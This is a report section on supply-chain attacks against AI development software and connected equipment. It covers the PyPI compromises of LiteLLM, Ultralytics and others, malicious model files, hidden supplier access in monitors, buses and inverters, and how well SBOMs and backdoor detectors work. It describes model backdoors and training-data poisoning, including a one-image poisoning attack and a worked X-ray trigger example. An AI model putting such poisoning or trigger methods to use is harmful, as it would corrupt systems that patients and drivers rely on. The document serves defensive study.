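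Limits on individual batteries would not prevent this, but a random delay would help. If every battery waited a random time of up to ten minutes before making a large change, the same 0.2 GW would arrive at an average of about 0.02 GW a minute. That is slow enough for a grid that redispatches every five minutes to respond. Like any such limit, the delay would protect the grid only if remote updates could not change it.

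## Recorded compromises of AI development software

The attacks on driving models, medical AI and power grids in the previous sections were experiments and simulations. Real attackers have also altered software that AI developers use, usually by getting a malicious version onto PyPI (the Python Package Index), the public site where programmers download Python packages. In the main cases below, the term "credentials" covers passwords, keys and access tokens, which are codes that programs use to log in.

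| Software | Date | Time available | What the malware did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly dependency | December 2022 | Up to 5 days | Uploaded files and login keys |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Over 12 hours | Mined cryptocurrency |
| Trivy security scanner | March 2026 | About 3 to 12 hours, depending on the component | Stole credentials |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | About 2.5 hours | Stole credentials |
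| PyTorch Lightning | April 2026 | Unclear | Stole credentials, published more infected packages |
| LiteLLM | October 2026 | About 2 hours | Stole credentials, loaded remote-control tools |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | November 2026 | About 45 minutes | Stole credentials |

### PyTorch and Ultralytics

PyTorch's "nightly" builds are experimental versions for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022 they depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own site. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer gave PyPI priority, so it fetched that package instead. PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December and warned everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux since 25 December. Its stable releases were unaffected.

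The malicious file collected details about the machine, SSH keys that give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It ran only if a program loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch's notice gives no download count. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

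Ultralytics publishes a popular package for detecting objects in images. Attackers got into the package's official build process, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). They tampered with a cache of files that the automated build reused, and the build then put their code into official releases. They later used an old access token that the project had not revoked to publish more altered versions, bringing the total to four.

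*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that a user found the Ultralytics code on PyPI did not match the project's source code on GitHub. Another user's processor was running at 100%. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) identifies the cause as a cryptocurrency miner. *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024) puts the package's downloads at almost 60 million, but that figure covers the package as a whole, so it is a poor guide to how many machines ran the miner.

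The project also published signed provenance records. From these, investigators learned that the first altered releases had come through the project's own build process and that the later ones had no provenance record. The records were accurate and very useful to the investigation, but a user who checked one of the first altered releases would have found nothing wrong with its provenance.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

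LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use language models from many companies through a single interface. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run Trivy automatically on their build servers, where it may have access to credentials.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so developers who used those labels received the attackers' code.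 This code stole credentials before running the normal scan, so the results looked as expected.

Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign from Trivy through several other targets, including the security company Checkmarx, to the PyPI packages LiteLLM and telnyx, a telephony library. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM used in its build process. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

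An engineer at the research company FutureSearch discovered the attack because the malware had a bug. It ran every time Python started, then started another copy of Python, which ran the malware again, until the machine crashed. Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed the attack if the attackers had written better code. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin in a code editor had installed LiteLLM automatically. The malware searched for passwords and keys, and on computer clusters it tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine.

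LiteLLM's developers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's other figures support the longer time. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The number of machines that downloaded them was probably much smaller, since a build server may download the same package many times a day.

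Developers who had set their software to use only an earlier version of LiteLLM were safe. The names of affected companies became known only in August, according to G DATA (2026), a German security company.

### Later cases in 2026

On 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises the code for training models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the attackers had taken over the publisher's account, and that the malware stole credentials and published more infected packages. According to the official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the root cause was still under investigation. In May, a wider campaign altered the Python package of the French AI company Mistral and more than 170 packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript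 packages.

LiteLLM had meanwhile rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October, that process "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers had stolen developers' GitHub tokens and used them to submit and approve the release. Neely (2026) adds in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that the attackers pointed the official process at a lookalike copy of the project's code.

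Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that this malware could load further code from a remote server as well as steal. According to Neely, nobody knew as of late October how many systems had installed it.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that in November attackers hijacked Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes malware that looked for credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for build services. The package averages about 190,000 downloads a month, so at that rate it would have been downloaded only about 200 times in the 45 minutes that the malicious versions were available. Even one of those downloads could matter a lot if it was on a build server with access to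 a company's products.

### Model files that run code when opened

A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Many PyTorch models are saved in a Python format called pickle, which can store instructions as well as numbers. A program may carry out those instructions when it loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face. One of them let a remote computer control any machine that loaded it. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Hugging Face removed both within a day of the report. Counts of malicious uploads do not measure how many developers loaded them.

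These files attack the computer, and the weights inside them may be normal. Safer formats store only the weights and some descriptive information, which prevents this kind of attack but not a backdoor in the weights.

### What the malware did to the models

Investigators of these packages have not reported that the malware changed any model's training data, weights or outputs. The malware in Ultralytics used some of its users' processing power, and the other attacks took files or credentials. A company that trained a camera model on an infected machine would have had a serious security failure, but as far as anyone knows, the model's ability to recognise stop signs would not have been affected. There also seems to be no public record of any of these altered packages reaching a vehicle, medical device or grid product, although connected equipment has been compromised in other incidents.

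Malware in the same position could change a model. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues showed this in *(A)iSpy* (2026) with a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, software that can both train and run models. The attacker also puts a marked image into the training data. When the add-on detects the mark, it makes the model learn much more from that image than from the others. With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time on each of three standard image datasets.

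If a carmaker installed such an add-on, the size of its dataset might protect it much less against poisoning. Nobody has reported such an attack outside the laboratory. Rahaman and colleagues cite the LiteLLM compromise as a precedent and date it to 2024, but it happened in March 2026. The malware in that case stole credentials and did not alter any training.

### From stolen credentials to an altered product

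Stolen credentials could endanger a product even if the malware itself never touches a model. Suppose a company that makes driver-assistance software runs the malicious version of LiteLLM on a build server:

1. The malware copies the token that the server uses to change code or publish releases.
2. The attacker logs in with the token and replaces a model file or alters the build instructions.
3. The server builds and signs the next update as usual.
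4. The carmaker sends the update to its customers' cars.

Attackers have carried out the equivalent of the first three steps against software libraries. Credentials stolen through Trivy probably gave them access to LiteLLM, and in October LiteLLM's own system signed the attackers' release. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen tokens to infect more packages, which then steal more tokens. No case here shows the cycle continuing into a car, a medical device or a power system, so that last step is an inference.

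A manufacturer may separate its systems much better than an open-source project does. Aqua Security found no sign that the Trivy attack had affected its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems with separate credentials and signing, and it reviews new open-source versions before adopting them, so the malicious release was never included. A medical device company that keeps the same approved library versions for months would also be unlikely to pick up one that was available for two hours.

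Approving libraries for the product does not protect an engineer's laptop, where an editor plugin may install the latest version of any package. Attackers can also use stolen tokens long after the malware is gone. In the Trivy case, about three weeks passed between the first theft and the malicious release. Whether an attacker can alter a product with a stolen token depends on what the token gives access to, particularly whether the same login can both change the software and approve its release.

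The attacker would then need to make a harmful change that could pass the manufacturer's tests, which takes different skills from stealing passwords. Most of these thieves seem to have wanted money. The Trivy malware, for example, also searched for cryptocurrency wallets. They could sell their access to someone who wants to alter a product, which would be more dangerous, but none of these reports describes such a sale.

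### What the records leave out

These cases are strong evidence that attackers can get malicious code into widely used AI software. They did it through a name clash, a build cache, a security scanner and stolen developer accounts, and they succeeded twice against LiteLLM in seven months. The records are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

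Nine recorded cases imply about ten compromises in total if investigators find 90% of them, and about 90 if they find 10%. Which rate is closer to the truth cannot be determined from the incident reports. The number of recorded cases may have been larger in 2026 because attackers became more active or because defenders became better at finding them.

Early reports can also contain errors. LiteLLM later acknowledged that some updates it published during the October investigation were inaccurate or incomplete, and it left them online alongside a corrected account.

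The attacks that came to light also had unusually visible effects. The Ultralytics miner used all of a processor's capacity, and the March version of LiteLLM crashed the machine. Malware that slightly changed a model's weights during training might do neither, and the model could still pass its accuracy tests. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. If there had been three, each with an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance that all three went unnoticed would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

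## Recorded cases in vehicles, medical devices and energy equipment

Investigators have also found risky supplier access in products already in use, including a hospital monitor, a city bus and solar equipment. As of early December 2026, no publicly known case links a compromised AI component to a confirmed injury, and most of the cases below don't involve AI. But they still show how much access a supplier can have to equipment in use, and how hard it is to tell whether a risky function was planted deliberately or left in through carelessness.

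### The Contec patient monitor

The CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, displays heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure and other vital signs. Other companies also sell it under their own names. After an outside researcher reported a vulnerability in the monitor, CISA examined three versions of its firmware to check Contec's proposed fixes.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that all three versions contained a function that copies files from a fixed internet address and overwrites the monitor's programs with them. Public records list the address as belonging to a university. Anyone who controlled that address might be able to take over the monitor, and staff who trusted false vital signs from it could give the wrong treatment.

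The monitor also sends patient data to the same address. When CISA connected one to a simulated network with a made-up patient, the monitor began transmitting readings as soon as it started up. CISA saw the device try to reach the university's address but did not see the two communicate.

CISA judged it very unlikely that the function was a clumsy way of installing updates. A normal update system checks that a file is genuine and records which version it has installed, and this function did neither. One of Contec's fixes left the network port off at start-up, but the function turned it back on before connecting.

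In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) that an attacker could exploit every affected monitor on a network at the same time. The agency knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. In July 2025 Contec released a patch that removes all networking from the monitors, so staff have to be with the patient to see the readings.

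The security company Claroty bought a monitor and extracted the firmware from its memory chip. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* argues that the function is most likely an insecure design rather than a backdoor. Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, so data in a hospital that followed the manuals would stay on the internal network. On this account, Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address instead of one from the ranges reserved for private networks.

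Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor during startup, and found no server offering files at the public address. But it also considered the design dangerous. In 2022 its researchers had used the flaw to take over a monitor, fake a patient's vital signs and make the device unusable.

Claroty's explanation seems more likely. An attacker trying to hide a connection would be unlikely to print its address in the manual, and the missing checks that CISA points to are as consistent with carelessness as with malice. But printing the address does not tell hospitals that the monitor will overwrite its own programs, and no one can determine the developers' intent from the firmware alone. A hospital would need to disconnect the monitor whether the function is a vulnerability, as Claroty's explanation implies, or Contec delivered a compromised component, as CISA's does.

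Neither investigation describes any AI in the device. But an AI program that used the monitor's readings to warn of a patient's decline would receive the same false numbers as the nurse.

### Remote access to Yutong buses

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old electric bus from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the Yutong bus could receive software updates remotely, unlike the VDL bus. Its connection, through a Romanian SIM card, gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply.

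Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. It found no internet connection to the cameras. The critical systems had only one external connection, which makes them easy to isolate. Ruter is adding a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that another company runs for Yutong and other customers. The provider has since fixed them, but until then an attacker might have been able to get in without going through Yutong or Ruter.

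Yutong denies that anyone could control or deactivate its European buses from China. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), the company says that the communication unit has no physical link to steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort functions, displays and diagnostic software.

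These accounts conflict on whether the connection can affect the bus's ability to move. Someone who can cut an electric bus's power can immobilise it without access to the steering or brakes. Ruter's account is more convincing than a general denial because Ruter examined an actual bus, but it has not reported shutting one down through Yutong's connection. Some later accounts go further than the test supports. For example, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says Ruter found that Yutong could disable the buses "at will".

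Other operators may be exposed differently. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) reports the British government's position that the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England get their updates in workshops, not remotely. In Denmark, the consultancy EY gave Yutong full marks for its documented handling of software updates, and the operator Movia concluded that it had no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses. EY's review therefore does little to challenge Ruter's finding.

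Ruter said that the risk was theoretical and that it had recorded no safety incidents. The role of AI is also doubtful. OECD's *Security Flaw in Chinese-Made Electric Buses Raises Remote Control Risks in Norway* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, calls the buses "AI-enabled systems or at least software-controlled vehicles". Ruter compares the buses' functions to those of a 2016 car and expects the risk to grow as buses gain more driver assistance and autonomy.

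### Newer tests on cars

In 2026 the security company Fortify Labs bought a BYD Shark 6, a pickup truck from a Chinese manufacturer, and simulated what a carmaker could do with its remote access to a vehicle. The Australian documentary programme *Four Corners* showed the demonstration. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the truck's software was up to date and that the company was not trying to break in, because carmakers can already send commands and updates to their vehicles.

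BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). A command sent through added wiring may reach parts that a remote command cannot. The test illustrates how someone could misuse a manufacturer's access, but it is not evidence that BYD or anyone else has done so.

Another test involved driver assistance, the function in these cases most likely to use AI. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* that Yanbo Xu and three other researchers studied three cars and manipulated driver-assistance functions after hacking only the infotainment system, which runs the screen, music and apps. They exploited vulnerabilities and did not find a component that a supplier had altered. But their result suggests that a compromised infotainment system could also affect driver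 assistance, even if the driving model was sound.

### Reports of hidden radios in inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Reuters attributed the findings to two unnamed people in the full report, which TechCentral republished. One said experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Utilities often use firewalls to block direct communication between inverters and China, and a hidden radio could bypass those firewalls.

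The sources did not name any manufacturers or say how many devices were affected, and Reuters could not determine how many the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy did not confirm the discovery. It said that manufacturers often fail to document functions properly and that such functions "may not have malicious intent". Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

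A second warning came that August, when the US highway agency advised checking solar-powered roadside equipment for hidden radios. The advisory did not make clear which equipment was suspect, as pv magazine pointed out.

Better evidence about hidden devices in inverters became available in January 2026. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the Department of Energy's laboratories inspected about 30 inverters. Two had communications that differed from their official documentation, but the department judged both differences unintentional and not malicious. It noted that the documentation often lists only the communication features a manufacturer has switched on, so an owner may find an undocumented radio.

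This makes the original story less convincing but does not disprove it. If 9.5% of all inverters contained a malicious device, a random sample of 30 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

A sample of that size therefore cannot rule out that hidden devices are present in fewer than about one in ten inverters, and the laboratories may not have chosen theirs at random. The published results cover only inverters, so they do not test the claim about batteries. In Denmark, an industry group reported unexplained components in imported energy equipment, but according to pv magazine, it later ruled out a link to the US inverter reports.

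Many inverters already have documented remote access, which is another possible route besides hidden radios. In DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), the head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council says that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", normally for safety or grid stability. His organisation represents European competitors of the Chinese manufacturers, but his motives don't affect whether inverters have this function. DW also reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

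Governments have acted on the risk without proof of an attack. In July 2026 the United States restricted new inverter models made in any foreign country, citing the danger of remote shutdown, according to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*.

### Inverters that stopped working

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped converting power and displayed an error message with instructions to contact the dealer. The inverters contained hardware and software from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer. This case had a confirmed physical effect, unlike the reports of hidden radios.

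heise online's *Photovoltaics* gives Deye's explanation. The company said that its contracts barred distributors from selling inverters in the United States without the required safety certification. Its devices regularly check whether they are authorised, and a failed check brings up the message without any human action. Deye said that only a few inverters were affected, all of them in the United States, and that it had not controlled any of them remotely.

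Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters with Deye technology, said the affected units were Deye-branded and had been sold without authorisation. It offered to help the owners even though it had not sold them the equipment.

BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a wider shutdown and reports that only inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the check probably depended on information from outside the device. Deye's statement that nobody sent a command could still be true, because a program can fetch a list of permitted locations or serial numbers and act on it automatically.

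Deye built in a function that could disable an inverter under a condition the owners had no say in. The stated purpose was safety, and there is no sign that Deye meant to harm the grid. But an attacker who gained control of the authorisation system might be able to disable every connected inverter at once. The number of inverters that stopped, the countries affected and whether the check needed a connection remain unconfirmed. None of these accounts mentions AI or reports an injury.

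### CrowdStrike's faulty update

An accident in July 2024 showed how quickly one supplier's error can spread. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that monitors computers for signs of attack and regularly updates its detection rules. On 19 July it released a rules file that crashed Windows computers when they loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed.

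The file reached customers by the same route that a malicious update would take. The customers trusted the supplier, and their computers accepted the file automatically. This makes the case a useful natural experiment, even though the file was not a machine-learning model and nobody had tampered with it.

In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its software. One expected 21 pieces of information, but the other supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the problem because their rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it. The fault stayed inactive until CrowdStrike released a rule that needed that item, much as a backdoor stays inactive until it is triggered.

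*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), a study led by the University of California, San Diego, used internet scans to compare which US hospital services responded before, during and after the incident. Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had at least one disrupted service.

The researchers counted 1,098 disrupted services. They classed 239 of these, or about 22%, as directly related to patient care, including services for health records, medical images and fetal monitoring. Most services came back within six hours, but a small share took more than two days.

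CrowdStrike strongly rejected the study, objecting that the researchers had not checked whether the affected hospitals used its software and that Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage at about the same time. Both objections are reasonable, so some of the 759 hospitals may have had unrelated problems. But the scans could detect only services that responded to the public internet, so they would have missed bedside computers and internal systems that crashed. The 34% figure is a rough measure of disruption and could be too high or too low.

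The study did not measure patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether the outage injured anyone, for example by delaying a scan.

A hidden change in behaviour would probably be much harder to notice than a crash. When a computer crashes, its user knows at once and can switch to paper records or phone a colleague. Thousands of customers reported the CrowdStrike failure within minutes, which made the common cause obvious. A backdoored X-ray program would keep running, so nobody would have a reason to use the backup. The researchers' scans would not have detected it either, because a server with an altered model still responds normally.

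The outage is therefore good evidence about how far and how fast an update can spread, but poor evidence about how long a hidden change would last or how many people it would harm. A subtle error could do less damage than a sudden crash in the first hour but more over a year.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Access | Intent | Strength of evidence | Confirmed physical effect | Known injuries |
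|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contec monitor | Fixed address could replace programs | Disputed, probably careless design | Strong: two firmware investigations | None outside tests | None |
| Yutong buses | Remote updates, battery and power control | No evidence of malice | Moderate: one operator's test, which Yutong disputes | None | None |
| BYD Shark 6 | Carmaker's access, simulated | Security research | Limited: BYD disputes the method | None outside the test | None reported |
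| Inverter radios | Possible hidden connection | Unknown | Weak: unnamed sources, few inspections | None | None reported |
| Deye inverters | Built-in authorisation check | Enforcing sales restrictions, by Deye's account | Good on the shutdown, weak on its scale | Inverters stopped | None reported |
| CrowdStrike | Automatic update | Accident | Strong on the crash, rougher on hospitals | Computers and hospital services stopped | Not measured |

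Only two cases had confirmed physical effects outside a test. In both, equipment stopped, and the evidence does not point to a hostile attacker. The cases that sound most like sabotage have no confirmed effect, and the claim about inverter radios has the weakest evidence of the group.

None of the recorded cases involved equipment that kept working but gave subtly wrong answers, which is the effect of most backdoors in the driving and medical experiments. The cases therefore cannot show how well a driver or doctor would cope with such a fault. They do suggest that the first steps towards harm are realistic. The Contec monitor, which the FDA had authorised, contained a dangerous function, whatever the reason for it. In the Deye case, the manufacturer had built in a function that later activated and stopped the equipment.

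Showing that a compromised AI component caused an injury would take more evidence than any of these investigations collected. Investigators would need the exact model that was running at the time, a clean copy to compare it with, and the inputs that led to the error. They would also have to show that the clean model would have acted differently and that the difference caused the injury. The function in Contec's monitor kept no record of which files it overwrote, so investigators who had the monitor might still be unable to reconstruct what it had been running.

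## Tests of component inventories, signatures and backdoor detection

Inventories, signatures and build records can help an investigator identify which model a product was running and where that model came from. Manufacturers can also use them to keep altered parts out of a product. But they do not show how a model behaves, so researchers have developed separate methods for finding backdoors.

### What each check establishes

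A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the software components in a product. When somebody discovers a new vulnerability, the manufacturer can search the list instead of examining every device. An AI-BOM adds models, datasets and training details.

A digital signature, made with the supplier's secret key, shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. A build attestation is a signed record of how the supplier made the file, including the source code, data and build system used.

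Suppose a company buys 100,000 labelled X-rays to train its program for finding collapsed lungs. Somebody at the labelling firm has added a small mark to 500 images of collapsed lungs and labelled them normal. The company doesn't know this. It trains the model, finds that it is accurate on ordinary scans, and signs it. The hospital then checks everything it receives:

| Check | Result in this example | Tampering it could reveal |
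|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Lists the right libraries | A library version known to be malicious |
| AI-BOM | Names the right model and dataset | A model derived from a source with known problems |
| Signature | Valid | A model file that someone swapped after signing |
| Build attestation | Matches the dataset and training program | A release built from somebody else's code |

Every record is accurate and every signature verifies, but the model still labels a collapsed lung as normal when the image contains the mark. The records become much more useful if the company later learns about the labelling firm, because it can then look up which models it trained on that dataset, and hospitals can find out whether they are running one of them.

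### How accurate software inventories are

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, compared four tools that generate SBOMs automatically, using 10,000 popular open-source projects in ten programming languages. For 600 projects in Python, Java and JavaScript, they also worked out the true list of components. With Python, for example, they installed each project and recorded which packages arrived. On average, the tools found these shares of the real components:

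| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| GitHub SBOM Tool | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |

The Python results matter most for AI, because developers usually train models with Python libraries. Even the best tool missed a third of the Python components, and more than half of those it listed were not on the true list. Some of the extra entries may be optional packages that the researchers' installation left out. Microsoft's tool gave the right version for 69.8% of the real Python components it found, compared with 22% to 31% for the other three tools.

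An SBOM is much less useful when it omits component versions. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up a common Python package, setuptools, in a vulnerability database. The search returned two known vulnerabilities when they included the exact version and six when they left it out, with no way to tell which of the six applied. After the March attack on LiteLLM, an SBOM without versions would have shown that a company used LiteLLM but not whether it had one of the malicious releases.

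Part of the problem lies with the projects. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that 74.4% of the packages in its test data had no explicit version. It also found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate at naming suppliers, information a manufacturer would need to trace parts from a compromised company.

Results also vary widely between programming languages. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Syft covered 43.78% of JavaScript dependencies and 100% of Rust dependencies, while Trivy covered 32.71% and 83.85%, respectively. Both tools produced an empty SBOM if a project had no lockfile, the file that records the exact version of each installed package. A buyer could wrongly conclude from an empty SBOM that the program has no outside components.

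Vehicles and electricity meters often run C or C++ code, which the accuracy test on 600 projects did not cover. For C++ projects, Bhuiyan and colleagues only compared the outputs of the GitHub and Microsoft tools with each other. Both tools listed 53.7% of the components that either one listed, and 41.7% when the versions had to match too.

These studies started from public source code. A manufacturer that fixes every version and generates the SBOM during its own build should do considerably better, because it has a record of what it installed, but it still has to trust the tool that generates the SBOM. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes attacks that exploit how some tools read project files and could let an attacker manipulate the SBOM. Attackers altered the Trivy scanner itself in March 2026.

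### What AI-BOMs should contain and what they leave blank

Governments have only recently agreed on what an AI-BOM should contain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of recommended contents in seven groups, covering the inventory itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

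For each model, the AI-BOM lists the producer, the version, a hash of the weights or model file, and the earlier models the developer fine-tuned or distilled it from. The AI-BOM for a driving model distilled from Alpamayo 2 Super would therefore name Alpamayo 2 Super as its teacher. The guidelines are voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

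In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general list for all software, adding a hash for each component and a signature from the SBOM's author. A hash can distinguish packages that a list of names cannot, such as the malicious package in the 2022 PyTorch attack, which had the same name as the genuine one. CISA applies the list to AI software but leaves extra AI-specific entries to other guidance. The update also gives buyers no way to test whether an SBOM is complete, according to the headline of TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

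Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much of this information model publishers provide. They ran an AI-BOM generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scored each AI-BOM out of 100 for completeness. The average was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

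| Information | Share of AI-BOMs that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The last row shows why a completeness score can mislead. Almost every AI-BOM had text in the description field, but all except 211 of those entries were only placeholders. Other results probably reflect how the generator works more than what the publishers disclosed. Several fields, including intended use, were blank for all 97,940 models, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may fail to extract some information.

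Most of the models in the sample generate text. Of the 1,082 image classifiers, which are closer to the models in cameras and X-ray programs, 914 had a named dataset. But a poisoned copy of a dataset could have the same name as the original, so the name doesn't show which one the developer used.

Some newer systems create the record while the model is training. Erfan and colleagues describe one, AIBoMGen, which produces a signed AI-BOM with hashes and details of the datasets and training environment. Others, such as Atlas and Laminator, use hardware security features to make the record harder to fake. These systems would make it difficult for a supplier to lie about its training data. In the X-ray example, though, the company isn't lying, and AIBoMGen would record the correct hash of a poisoned dataset.

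### Two ways to find poisoned training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two well-known methods from 2018 for finding poisoned training examples. They use a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an image. Images with the same trigger tend to produce similar activations, even if they otherwise have little in common.

The spectral method takes all the training images with one label and finds the direction in which their activations vary most. Each image then gets a score:

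s = ((a − ā) · v)²

Here a stands for the image's activations, ā for the average activations for that label, and v for the direction. Suppose the clean images are at 0 along this direction and the poisoned ones are at 5. If 10% of the images are poisoned, the average is 0.5, so clean images score 0.25 and poisoned ones score 20.25.

Activation clustering splits the images with each label into two groups based on how similar their activations are. If one group is much smaller than the other, the method flags it as suspicious. It needs a size threshold because it always produces two groups, even when every image is clean.

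Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, combined the two methods into a single score. The test used PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays for training, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten everyday categories. The trigger was a bright square in the corner. Each row below is an average over five training runs:

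| Dataset | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Poisoned images that clustering found | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.545 |

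The last column gives the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the X-rays, the combined score beat the spectral method alone, which reached 0.894 to 0.986. It is unclear whether the combined score improved on clustering alone, because clustering already found nearly all the poisoned images.

On CIFAR-10, both methods failed when the attacker poisoned the most images. Each category starts with 5,000 images, and poisoning 10% of the dataset adds another 5,000 to the target category, so half of that category is poisoned. Tamang set clustering to flag a group only if it made up at most 35% of its category, which probably explains why the method flagged nothing.

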